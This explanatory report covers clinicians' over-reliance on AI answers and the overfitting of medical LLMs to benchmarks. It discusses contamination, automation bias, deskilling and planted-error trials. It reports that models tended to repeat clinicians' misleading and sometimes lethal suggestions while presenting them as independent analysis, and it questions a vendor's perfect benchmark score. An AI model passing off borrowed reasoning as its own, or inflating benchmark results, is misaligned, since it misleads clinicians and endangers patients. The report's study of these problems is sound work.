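# Over-reliance on AI answers in clinical care and the overfitting of medical models to benchmarks

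## Language models in clinics and the tests used to judge them

Large language models (LLMs) learn from very large amounts of text and then answer questions and write text on request. Clinicians now ask them about patients, and developers and hospitals judge them largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In *PediatricsMQA*, an August 2025 paper presenting a new benchmark for children's medicine, Bahaj, Chetouani and Ghogho warned that people might over-rely on models "in sensitive clinical settings, where errors could cause real harm". They added that tuning models to their benchmark "may lead to overfitting, limiting their effectiveness in real-world pediatric care".

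Over-reliance here means accepting a wrong AI answer that a proper check would have rejected. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake of rejecting or ignoring a correct answer. A model overfits to a benchmark when its score improves because of features of that test that do not carry over to the real task. Bahaj and colleagues gave each risk one sentence and tested neither, so the evidence on both must come from other sources.

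### What clinicians use the models for

The American Medical Association, a professional body for US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. In its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of those who answered the question reported at least one use of AI in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure what AI their practice offered.

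Doctors most commonly used AI to summarize medical research and standards of care (39%). Most of the other common uses were paperwork: discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30%), billing codes and visit notes (28%), chart summaries (28%), and draft replies to patients' messages (19%). Only 17% used AI to help with diagnosis. These figures are self-reported, and the survey covered all kinds of AI, so some of this use will not involve an LLM.

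Usage logs give more precise figures, though only for a single product. OpenEvidence is a US platform that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. In October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published an analysis of its traffic in JAMA, covering 952,008 clinicians and about 271 million questions. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of the questions. Questions about treatment and management (33.1% of the total) were more than twice as common as questions about diagnosis (13.9%), according to figures in *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions* (Yesil, 2026).

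The share of questions outside the doctor's own specialty ranged from 35% among oncologists to 88% among emergency physicians. Emergency medicine draws on every specialty, so the top figure is less alarming than it looks, but doctors are still less likely to notice a wrong answer outside their own field. Physicians within ten years of graduation were the heaviest users relative to their share of the workforce. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) connects this with the years in which clinical judgement is still forming.

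The JAMA study counted questions and did not check the answers. Some of its authors and its publisher also have conflicts of interest. Iamedicale's *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary, points out that three of the authors work for the company and that the JAMA Network licenses content to the platform.

Neither count lists medication review separately, though questions about medicines presumably make up a good part of the treatment category. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research and education centre, says he uses OpenEvidence for a simple look-up such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

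### From general chatbot to patient record

Rodman's habit runs across two kinds of product, and hospitals have begun to add another. They differ mainly in what the model can see.

A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is the same product the public uses. Its only information about the patient is what the clinician types or pastes in.

A clinician product combines a similar model with a search of medical sources, and its maker restricts it to health professionals. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes one that is free to verified physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. The product draws on peer-reviewed studies, clinical guidelines and public health guidance, and attaches citations. It includes ready-made prompts for common tasks, such as reasoning through a differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain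 a patient's symptoms) and drafting referral letters. OpenAI tells users to verify the information independently and leaves them responsible for every care decision. Citations make checking easier, but the editorial that JAMA ran beside the usage study warned, according to Iamedicale, that a reference does not guarantee that the platform interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient.

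With a tool connected to the patient's record, the clinician no longer has to retell the case. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which Stanford built after an earlier in-house chatbot required staff to copy and paste from the chart. ChatEHR adds the patient's record, often several years of it, to the model's input. In the first three months, 1,075 trained users ran about 23,000 sessions, and the most common request was for a summary.

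In a sample of 719 of those summaries, Shah and colleagues estimated an average of 0.73 statements per summary with no support in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it, such as a laboratory value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5. Half of the summaries had at most one such error. A tired doctor skimming the same chart may well do worse, but a reader can't tell which half a summary belongs to without checking the record. Shah and colleagues use "hallucination" only for the unsupported statements. In common usage, and in the sections that follow, the word covers any fluent statement by a model that is false or has no support in its sources.

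All of these count as clinical decision support when a clinician uses them to get information or a recommendation about a particular patient. The hospital does not always know about this use. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) takes the success of OpenEvidence as a sign that doctors often bypass their IT departments to use AI in care. A hospital has to install a tool like ChatEHR and can test it first, but a licensed doctor can sign up for a clinician product without the hospital's involvement.

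### How a benchmark turns an answer into a score

Whoever does the choosing, a hospital or a single doctor, will soon meet a benchmark score. An invented example shows where such a number comes from. It uses a vignette, the short written patient case familiar from medical exams:

*A three-week-old boy has vomited forcefully after every feed for four days. The vomit is milky, never green, and he is hungry again straight away. What is the most likely diagnosis? (A) Gastro-oesophageal reflux. (B) Pyloric stenosis. (C) Twisted bowel. (D) Cow's milk allergy.*

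The right answer is B, a thickened muscle blocking the outlet of the boy's stomach. A program sends the vignette to the model with an instruction to reply with one letter, then compares that letter with the answer key. The model gets a point only if it replies B. The program repeats this for every question in the set, and the score is the share the model got right, so 900 right answers out of 1,000 is a score of 90%. Blind guessing among four options would score about 25%.

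MedQA, a widely used medical benchmark, uses questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Researchers interpret models' scores by comparing them with human results. *From Small to Large* (2026) uses a pass mark of 60% and an expert score of 87%. All fourteen models in that study passed, and the best beat the expert score by 7.7 percentage points.

Bahaj and colleagues also chose multiple choice, with four to six options per question, because they think it measures a model's knowledge more exactly than open questions do. They have a point, since a letter can be scored without interpretation. But the format also gives the model a short list that includes the correct diagnosis, and a parent who brings in a vomiting baby won't supply such a list.

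A rubric-graded benchmark drops the list. The model gets the same case with an open question, say "What should I do next?", and writes a free-text answer. A grader then goes through criteria that experts wrote for this case, each with its own points. For the boy above they might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Names pyloric stenosis as the likeliest cause | +5 |
| Recommends an ultrasound scan of the abdomen | +4 |
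| Says to check the salts in the blood and correct them before any operation | +6 |
| Warns that green vomit would signal an emergency | +3 |
| Advises an acid-reducing medicine and a review in two weeks | −6 |

A model that names pyloric stenosis, recommends the scan and stops would earn 9 of the 18 possible points, or 50%, on a case for which multiple choice would have given it full marks. If it also suggested the acid-reducing medicine and a two-week wait, its score would drop to 3 points, or 17%. The benchmark's overall score is the average over all its cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI released one such benchmark, HealthBench Professional, alongside its clinician product.

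The rubric grades something closer to what a clinician would read, but it requires more judgement calls. Someone had to decide that the blood salts deserve six points and the green vomit three. A grader, either a physician or another AI model, then has to decide whether a vague sentence about "routine bloods" meets the criterion.

Either kind of score can mislead. Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. If the vignette and its answer key were on a website that the developer copied, the model may produce "B" from memory. Overfitting can occur without such a leak. A developer who tries twenty versions of a model on the same test and keeps the top scorer has selected partly for the quirks of the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. For example, the real boy may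 have been born six weeks early, and his father may mention only that he "isn't keeping much down".

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) applies it to tests built from licensing-exam questions and argues that researchers should check such tests against real clinical data before treating them as measures of progress. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on LLM benchmarks, says that a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading" when construct validity is low.

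### Why the two risks belong together

Clinicians need to know how good a model is on average because few have time to check every answer in full, and many of the questions lie outside their specialty. They decide in advance how much to trust the model, and often their main evidence is a benchmark score. If overfitting has inflated the score, they will trust the model too much and check it less, and wrong answers that a check would have caught will reach patients. A poor test can also make a good model look weak, so clinicians may ignore its right answers.

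Vendors clearly expect benchmark scores to persuade, and they dispute them. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note that specialised clinical assistants are often considered safer or more reliable than general models. In their own comparison, the general models performed better. After a journal published the study in June 2026, OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. Spichak reports that the company complained of contamination, among other things, because MedQA and the study's other benchmark had been available for the general models to train on. Peer reviewers had raised the same concern, and the researchers had responded by adding 100 questions based on real physicians' queries and having physicians judge the answers blind. In September, Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st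 perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that the company's model had achieved this score on MedQA, one of the two benchmarks in its contamination complaint.

Hospitals also rely on benchmarks. Stanford used results from MedHELM, a collection of 37 medical benchmarks, to help choose the models for ChatEHR. Shah and colleagues then found that benchmarks were not enough for monitoring the chat tool once staff could ask it anything. Only ten of the twenty most common tasks in the logs matched a task already listed in MedHELM.

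It is harder to say how much a benchmark score sways an individual doctor. When the AMA asked 422 physicians what evidence they look for before using an AI tool, half picked peer-reviewed literature and 40% picked US clinical trials (each could choose two). But the literature on OpenEvidence, which many of them use, is small. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found 11 studies, all limited in scope or confined to niche areas. Peer-reviewed papers also quite often rely on benchmark results themselves. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) observes that physicians put millions of questions a week to AI tools, yet researchers still evaluate those tools largely on hypothetical or exam-style questions.

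## How clinicians come to accept wrong AI answers

A benchmark score may affect how much a doctor trusts a model in general, but doctors over-rely on individual answers, usually while other patients are waiting.

### One consultation, step by step

The vomiting three-week-old from the exam question, still an invented case, is described differently in an emergency department. His father says he "isn't keeping much down". The triage nurse has typed "forceful vomits" into the notes. The doctor, who sees few babies this young, thinks of reflux. She tells an AI product for clinicians that a three-week-old has been vomiting after feeds for four days, looks well and probably has reflux, and she asks what to advise.

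Within a few seconds, the doctor gets a reply that confirms reflux is common at this age, recommends smaller feeds, a thickener and a review in two weeks, and cites a guideline. A colleague who didn't know enough to answer might hesitate or offer to look it up. The model's wrong answer has the same tone and layout as its right ones, so the doctor gets no such warning. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, calls this the "fluency trap".

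The answer then becomes an anchor, meaning that later judgements stay close to it. The doctor goes back to the father and asks him about reflux. A brief from AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, describes two habits that fit her case. Clinicians may stop considering less common diagnoses after an AI model makes a plausible suggestion. They may also scrutinise an answer less when it matches what they already suspected, and she had suspected reflux before she typed anything.

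She could still check the answer against the guideline. Opening it would take a minute, and reading enough to know whether it covers this baby might take ten. Most of the answers she has checked before were right, so with a full waiting room, ten minutes seems like a poor use of time. For any single question, she may even be right to skip the check, which is why telling clinicians to "always verify" probably achieves little. She accepts the answer and sends the boy home, where he keeps losing fluid and salts.

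Automation bias is the human tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it can cause, and the doctor made both. An error of commission means following wrong AI advice despite having information against it, as she did when she recommended a thickener despite contrary evidence in the nurse's note. An error of omission means failing to act because the AI did not prompt the action, as she did when she ordered no ultrasound scan or blood test because the answer mentioned neither.

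Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. A careful reader could check every sentence in the reply and find that everything it says about reflux is true. A chart summary that leaves out a drug allergy poses the same problem, because no sentence in it looks wrong.

### What a proper check involves

In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, Sam Ashoo (2026), a physician who writes a newsletter on AI in medicine, divides the check into three levels. The easiest is whether the source exists and contains what the model attributes to it. The boy's doctor would have passed the answer on this test, since the guideline is real and does recommend thickened feeds for reflux. The test would catch other errors, however. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes an answer that argued for the nerve disease ALS by citing an electromyogram,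 a test of the muscles' electrical activity. Researchers had planted the error as part of a trial. The physicians could have caught it by checking the case file, which contained no electromyogram.

The next level is checking whether the model's answer represents the source accurately. This takes longer because the clinician has to know the evidence well enough to spot an overstated finding or a missed exclusion. Suppose the answer includes the guideline's advice on thickeners but omits a warning two paragraphs later that forceful vomiting in the first two months of life needs investigation. Only a clinician who reads further in the guideline will find the omission.

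The last level is whether the conclusion fits this patient. A model can summarise several studies accurately and still combine them into a bad recommendation. Some of the deciding facts may not be on the screen, so the doctor has to ask how far the vomit travels, weigh the baby and feel his abdomen. The model's explanation of its reasoning can't replace these checks. Ashoo points out that the model generates the explanation too, so it may be plausible without showing how the model reached the answer.

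Ashoo asks why a doctor would use an AI at all if she had to do all this for every answer, since she would have done most of the work of answering the question herself. He overstates the dilemma, because someone looking up a drug dose can often stop after opening the source and save the slow checks for decisions that would be hard to undo. But that only works if clinicians check harder when more is at stake, and the one result Ashoo cites on this point is discouraging. In a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. About 13% of them found none, and detection did not improve as the clinical stakes rose. The encounters were simulated, and senior doctors might do better.

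Ashoo also cites a 2026 study in which the evidence supported only 60% to 65% of what GPT-3.5, o3-mini and GPT-5 produced in medical assessments. That figure is somewhat suspect, because the three models are years apart in ability yet scored almost the same. The scores may depend more on how the researchers counted support than on how good the models are.

### When accepting AI answers helps on balance

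Accepting answers without a check does not always hurt patients. If the model is right often enough, a trusting doctor will do better than a suspicious one. A simple model shows how often is enough. It assumes that each case has one right answer, and that the clinician either adopts the AI's answer or keeps their own. It needs five numbers:

- a is the AI's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right.
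- q_r is how often clinicians accept the AI's answer when it is right.
- q_w is how often they accept it when it is wrong.
- h_r is how often unaided clinicians are right on the cases the AI gets right.
- h_w is how often unaided clinicians are right on the cases the AI gets wrong.

Over-reliance shows up as a high q_w and under-reliance as a low q_r.

Adopting the AI's answer changes the result in only two situations. If the AI is right and the clinician would have been wrong, the patient gains. This happens in a share a·q_r·(1 − h_r) of all cases. If the AI is wrong and the clinician would have been right, the patient loses, and this happens in a share (1 − a)·q_w·h_w. The tool helps only when the gains exceed the losses, which rearranges to:

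a > q_w·h_w / (q_w·h_w + q_r·(1 − h_r))

In a hypothetical example, clinicians accept 90% of the AI's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones (q_r = 0.9, q_w = 0.5). Unaided, they solve 80% of the cases the AI gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong (h_r = 0.8, h_w = 0.6). The break-even accuracy is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.18), or 62.5%. The table applies the same values to two AI tools, one with accuracy well above 62.5% and one below it.

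| Per 1,000 cases (illustrative) | AI accuracy 90% | AI accuracy 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers from unaided clinicians | 780 | 710 |
| Gained by adopting the AI's right answers | +162 | +99 |
| Lost by adopting the AI's wrong answers | −30 | −135 |
| Right answers from clinicians with the AI | 912 | 674 |

The better tool adds 13.2 percentage points and the worse one costs 3.6.

A benchmark score gives a hospital, at best, an estimate of a. The other four numbers depend on the hospital's staff and their cases, and they matter a lot. If clinicians accepted only 25% of wrong answers instead of 50%, the break-even would fall from 62.5% to about 45%. An AI can also help clinicians who are more accurate than it is. In this example, an AI with an accuracy of 65% would still raise clinicians' accuracy by about one percentage point from their unaided 73%, because they reject half of its wrong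 answers.

Clinicians also make errors by rejecting correct AI answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for the model alone. An August 2026 essay in JAMA, as reported by Medical Economics, suggests that physicians who oversee AI might make care worse. In the essay's illustrative example, clinicians with the AI do better than the AI alone until its accuracy reaches about 94%. Above that, they lose more by overruling right answers than they gain by catching wrong ones.

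The model leaves out several things, most importantly the severity of errors. It counts a missed cancer and a slightly late referral as one error each. In the 90% column, the AI produces 162 gains and 30 losses, so if the average loss does more than 5.4 times as much harm as the average gain prevents, the tool is harmful overall despite its better score. The model also leaves out that a doctor can accept part of an answer, such as the diagnosis but not the drug, or phone a specialist instead of accepting or rejecting it.

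The formula also assumes that when the AI is wrong, clinicians who know the right answer are as likely to accept the AI's answer as clinicians who are guessing. Those who know the right answer presumably resist more, in which case the formula overestimates the losses.

Finally, the five numbers are not constant. The table holds h_r and h_w fixed while a changes, so its two columns describe different mixes of cases, which is why the unaided clinician's result drops from 780 to 710. In practice, q_w might rise as the model improves, the AI's accuracy depends partly on what the clinician types, and the clinician's skill may change as they use the AI.

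### Whether rarer errors are harder to catch

AHRQ raises the possibility that when AI models rarely make errors, clinicians will grow less vigilant and miss the few that remain, an effect known as vigilance decrement. This is plausible for anyone who has approved a long run of similar, correct answers.

Suppose the model in the example improves from 90% to 95% accuracy, and clinicians relax so much that they accept 90% of its wrong answers instead of 50%. The model then makes half as many mistakes, but the losses per 1,000 cases fall only from 30 to 27.

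This effect is limited, however, because clinicians can't accept more than 100% of wrong answers. If they accept 50% now, becoming less vigilant can at worst double that share, which would cancel a halving of the error rate. If they are more like the juniors who missed 84% of hallucinations, their vigilance can't fall much further, and nearly all of the improvement would reach patients. The concern therefore applies mainly to clinicians who check answers well today.

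Rarer errors may also be harder to catch. A strong model has presumably stopped making mistakes on textbook cases, and its remaining mistakes will tend to involve unusual patients, with whom clinicians also do worse. Clinicians would more often have been wrong about these patients without the AI, so accepting its wrong answer does less harm than it seems to. A proper test would vary how often a model errs while keeping its errors equally hard to catch.

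### How clinicians mislead the model

The boy's doctor wrote "probably reflux" in her question, and the model's answer was reflux. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong this kind of influence is, using 61 case records from the New England Journal of Medicine and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps for a case on its own. It then received the same case with a clinician's reasoning attached. In one version, an expert's reasoning included the correct diagnosis. The other version imitated an inexperienced clinician who left the correct diagnosis off the list and recommended some steps that could harm the patient.

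The models changed their answers to match the expert's more closely, even though they were told to do their own analysis. The share of runs that had at least three diagnoses in common with the expert's list rose from 65.8% before the models saw the list to 93.5% afterwards. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Lopez and colleagues call this "content steering". They distinguish it from ordinary flattery because the model presents the clinician's ideas as its own independent analysis, which makes the borrowing hard to see.

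The models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average when given the expert's reasoning, and 5.4 points less often when given the misleading reasoning. But the expert's list already contained the correct diagnosis, and Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily separate better reasoning from copying. A doctor who already has the right diagnosis on her list gains little from seeing it repeated. She most needs a second opinion when it is missing, and in those cases her input made the models less likely to include it.

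Models varied widely around these averages. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points to misleading input, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting had no measurable loss. The gap was just as wide for harmful advice. Expert raters had graded each bad recommendation by the harm it could do. Of those that could kill the patient, GPT-4o repeated 77.8%, GPT-5 on its high setting 25.9% and Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting 11.1%. Fourteen of the 21 configurations repeated a suggestion less often the more dangerous it was. These percentages are already dated because newer models have replaced all of those tested. Misleading input will probably still make newer models less reliable, since a model that ignored what clinicians told it would be useless.

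Patients can have the same effect. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026), biased input from simulated patients substantially lowered the diagnostic accuracy of six models, with the largest drops in the less capable ones. Lopez and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy in three models by changing the prompt, especially by stating that the clinician was unsure, but prompt engineering gave limited protection in the patient study.

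According to Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, a paper in JAMA Internal Medicine argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's accumulate rather than cancel out. Expecting them to cancel out assumes that they are independent. Suppose a doctor is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and an independent model is right 90% of the time. The model would be right in 18 of those 20 cases, and she could correct herself. If her wrong answer leads the model to agree with her in half of those 18, she can correct herself in only nine. In the other nine, she gets what looks like confirmation from a second source and will probably be more confident than if she had never asked.

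Doctors and models can also make the same error without either influencing the other. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports on a study in NEJM AI in which models showed the same kinds of cognitive bias as doctors, often to a greater degree. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (2026) gives an example of anchoring by a model. A patient with known epilepsy collapses, and the heart tracing shows complete heart block, which can cause a collapse, but the model picks seizure as the cause. A tired doctor who had just read "epilepsy" in the notes could easily make the same mistake, and then neither would correct the other.

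This does not prove that a doctor using a model generally does worse than a doctor alone. By the break-even formula, a good enough model will still produce more gains than losses, even if it shares some of the doctor's errors. But a test that gives the model only a neutral vignette will overstate how many of the doctor's mistakes the model can correct once she has told it what she thinks.

### Deskilling and the colonoscopy study

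Clinicians who leave a task to a machine may become worse over time at doing it alone. The best-known evidence for this deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI used in colonoscopy is an image-recognition system rather than an LLM, and it marks suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years of experience.

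Before they began using AI, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which are more dangerous, did not change.

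The detection rate in the 734 examinations with AI was 25.3%. This was about three points higher than the 22.4% rate without AI in the same period, but still lower than the rate in the earlier period. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suggest that some randomised trials overstate the benefit of AI, because regular use of it has weakened the skills of the doctors in the control group.

The acceptance model also shows how deskilling can make a tool look more useful even as the clinicians using it become less accurate. Suppose deskilling cuts h_r from 0.8 to 0.7 and h_w from 0.6 to 0.5, while the AI's accuracy stays at 90%. Clinicians' accuracy with the AI falls from 91.2% to 89.8%. The tool's apparent benefit still grows from 13.2 points to 21.8, because clinicians' unaided accuracy falls further, from 78% to 68%.

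The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas to find, which would also explain the three Polish figures. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. That freed the centres to take more people off their waiting lists, and diagnostic examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 against 62. The adjustment for age used only two bands, under 60 and over, and the records gave no reason for the examination in more than a third of cases. However, the later group also included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and Budzyń and colleagues take that as a sign that the drop is real.

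The paper lists other weaknesses. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, as one would expect if the high rates were partly luck. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so it can't show whether they were hurrying.

A later trial in Norway found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment, neither group's rate after removal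 differed significantly from its rate before AI.

The two studies asked somewhat different questions. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas in Norway the AI had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues infer that deskilling may fade once the AI is removed. If so, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for what happened in Poland. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over 28 years, but long enough to get used to having AI checking the screen too. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that regular users become less motivated and less focused without the AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them find polyps.

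The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That group had about 17 more months of practice by then and might have been expected to improve, so a flat result could mean that some learning did not happen. Pedersen and colleagues mention a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after the system's introduction. That study ran for three years, long enough for ordinary learning to mask a loss.

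Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish and Norwegian papers, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the phenomenon. Sánchez grades the Polish finding as a "signal", his label for results that rest on a single study or on a design open to confounding. That grade seems about right, and van Zyl goes too far when he calls the finding the clearest real-world demonstration that continuous AI support can depress unaided performance.

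The findings on spotting polyps may not apply to reasoning with a language model. Van Zyl suggests that clinicians who see a list of diagnoses first might lose skill because they get less practice at generating their own and come to doubt their judgement when it differs from the model's output. However, the studies of language models he relies on did not involve clinicians. One found that people who had written essays with an AI's help wrote worse once it was taken away. Another surveyed 666 people and found that frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, but this could equally be because weaker thinkers use the tools more.

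Van Zyl's concern about trainees is harder to dismiss. Specialists who rely on a model for a few months can return to their old habits, as the Norwegian veterans perhaps did, but junior doctors who have always asked the model first may never form those habits. A before-and-after study like the Polish one could not detect this, because these doctors have never practised without a model. Recent graduates are the heaviest users of OpenEvidence relative to their numbers.

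## Experiments that gave clinicians wrong AI advice

Researchers can't easily measure how often clinicians accept wrong AI answers in ordinary practice, because nobody records which answers were wrong. They therefore deliberately put errors in AI advice and count how many of them clinicians accept. Most of these experiments use vignettes, and in several, about half of the advice is wrong, far more than any hospital would tolerate.

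### Wrong suggestions in breast imaging

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with the help of what they described as an AI system. In the main set of 40 images, 12 of its suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of images correctly. When it was wrong, this fell to about 20% among the least experienced and roughly 45% among the most experienced, according to Sánchez. Nobody graded the images without the AI, so some of those 12 images may have been hard to grade anyway.

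In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) dealt with that problem by writing two versions of every case. They gave 20 radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. For each case, half of the residents saw the right estimate and half saw a wrong one.

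The ten early-stage residents chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The ten advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. This suggests that experience helps, though the wrong estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points and someone who knew the field could have spotted them easily. The early-stage residents were less confident in the wrong estimates, rating their confidence 3 out of 5 compared with 4 for the right ones, but they often followed them anyway.

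### Forty-four physicians trained to use AI

The central experiment with a language model is a trial in Pakistan that Qazi and colleagues published in NEJM AI in April 2026. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult diagnostic advice from GPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For 22 of them, the advice was unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the advice on three vignettes. Looking at the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

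According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), physicians listed three possible diagnoses for each case, with the findings for and against each, then named their top choice and up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored each part.

Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The gap was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. On the top diagnosis alone, the groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted gap was 18.3 points.

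The journal article and the 2025 preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, report the same mean scores but different 95% confidence intervals for the 14-point gap. The preprint's interval is 8.3 to 19.7 points. Since the means are the same, the researchers presumably changed the statistical model and not the data. More confusingly, some accounts, including Ashoo's, give only the figures of 90% and 76%, which are for the top diagnosis, a secondary outcome.

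The 14-point gap is an average over six vignettes, only three of which had errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed ones was about 28 points. It was probably even larger among the physicians who read the advice, since those who never opened it could not have been misled by it.

But part of that gap comes from the benefit of good advice. Both groups had the AI, so the trial compares good advice with bad advice and doesn't show how either group would have done without any. Wrong advice does no harm to the score of a physician who would have missed the diagnosis unaided, yet she still scores lower than a colleague in the other group who got it right only because of good advice.

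*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a separate trial in Pakistan that allows a rough comparison with physicians working without AI. Its 58 physicians also had AI training and 75 minutes for up to six vignettes, but there were no planted errors. Those without an LLM averaged 42.6%, and those with one averaged 71.4%. If the vignettes in the two trials were equally hard, Qazi's physicians with the half-wrong advice, who averaged 73.3%, scored about 30 points higher than they would have without AI. The vignettes probably weren't equally hard, since Qazi's error-free group also outscored the LLM users in the other trial by more than 13 points. Still, the 14-point gap is not evidence that Qazi's physicians would have been better off without the tool.

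Ashoo also concludes that AI training made no difference to automation bias, but the trial can't support this because every participant had the training. It supports only the weaker claim that 20 hours of training do not make physicians immune. Qazi's team has since reused the half-wrong design with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, to test a way of prompting physicians to check the AI's answers.

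### Students, nurses and junior clinicians

People with less training appear to do worse, although the experiments on them are more artificial. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 medical students 25 questions in the style of the US licensing exam. The students had finished their foundation courses but not begun their main hospital placements. One group saw no explanations, another saw correct AI-generated ones, and a third saw misleading ones that often drew a false conclusion from true premises.

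According to *Study* (Solan, 2026), a news report on the trial, students with no explanation got 21% of the questions right, compared with 23% for those with correct explanations and 9% for those with misleading ones. Both kinds of explanation raised confidence by about the same amount, from 1.42 on a three-point scale to 1.90 and 1.92. Students who had seen misleading explanations were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

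The 21% score matters most for interpreting the other results because it is close to the 20% expected from blind guessing on five-option questions, the usual format for this exam. That group's wrong answers also look like guesses. The students chose the option that the misleading explanation would have promoted in 25% of their errors, the share expected from picking at random among four wrong options. In the misleading group, that option made up 70% of errors, or about 64% of all answers.

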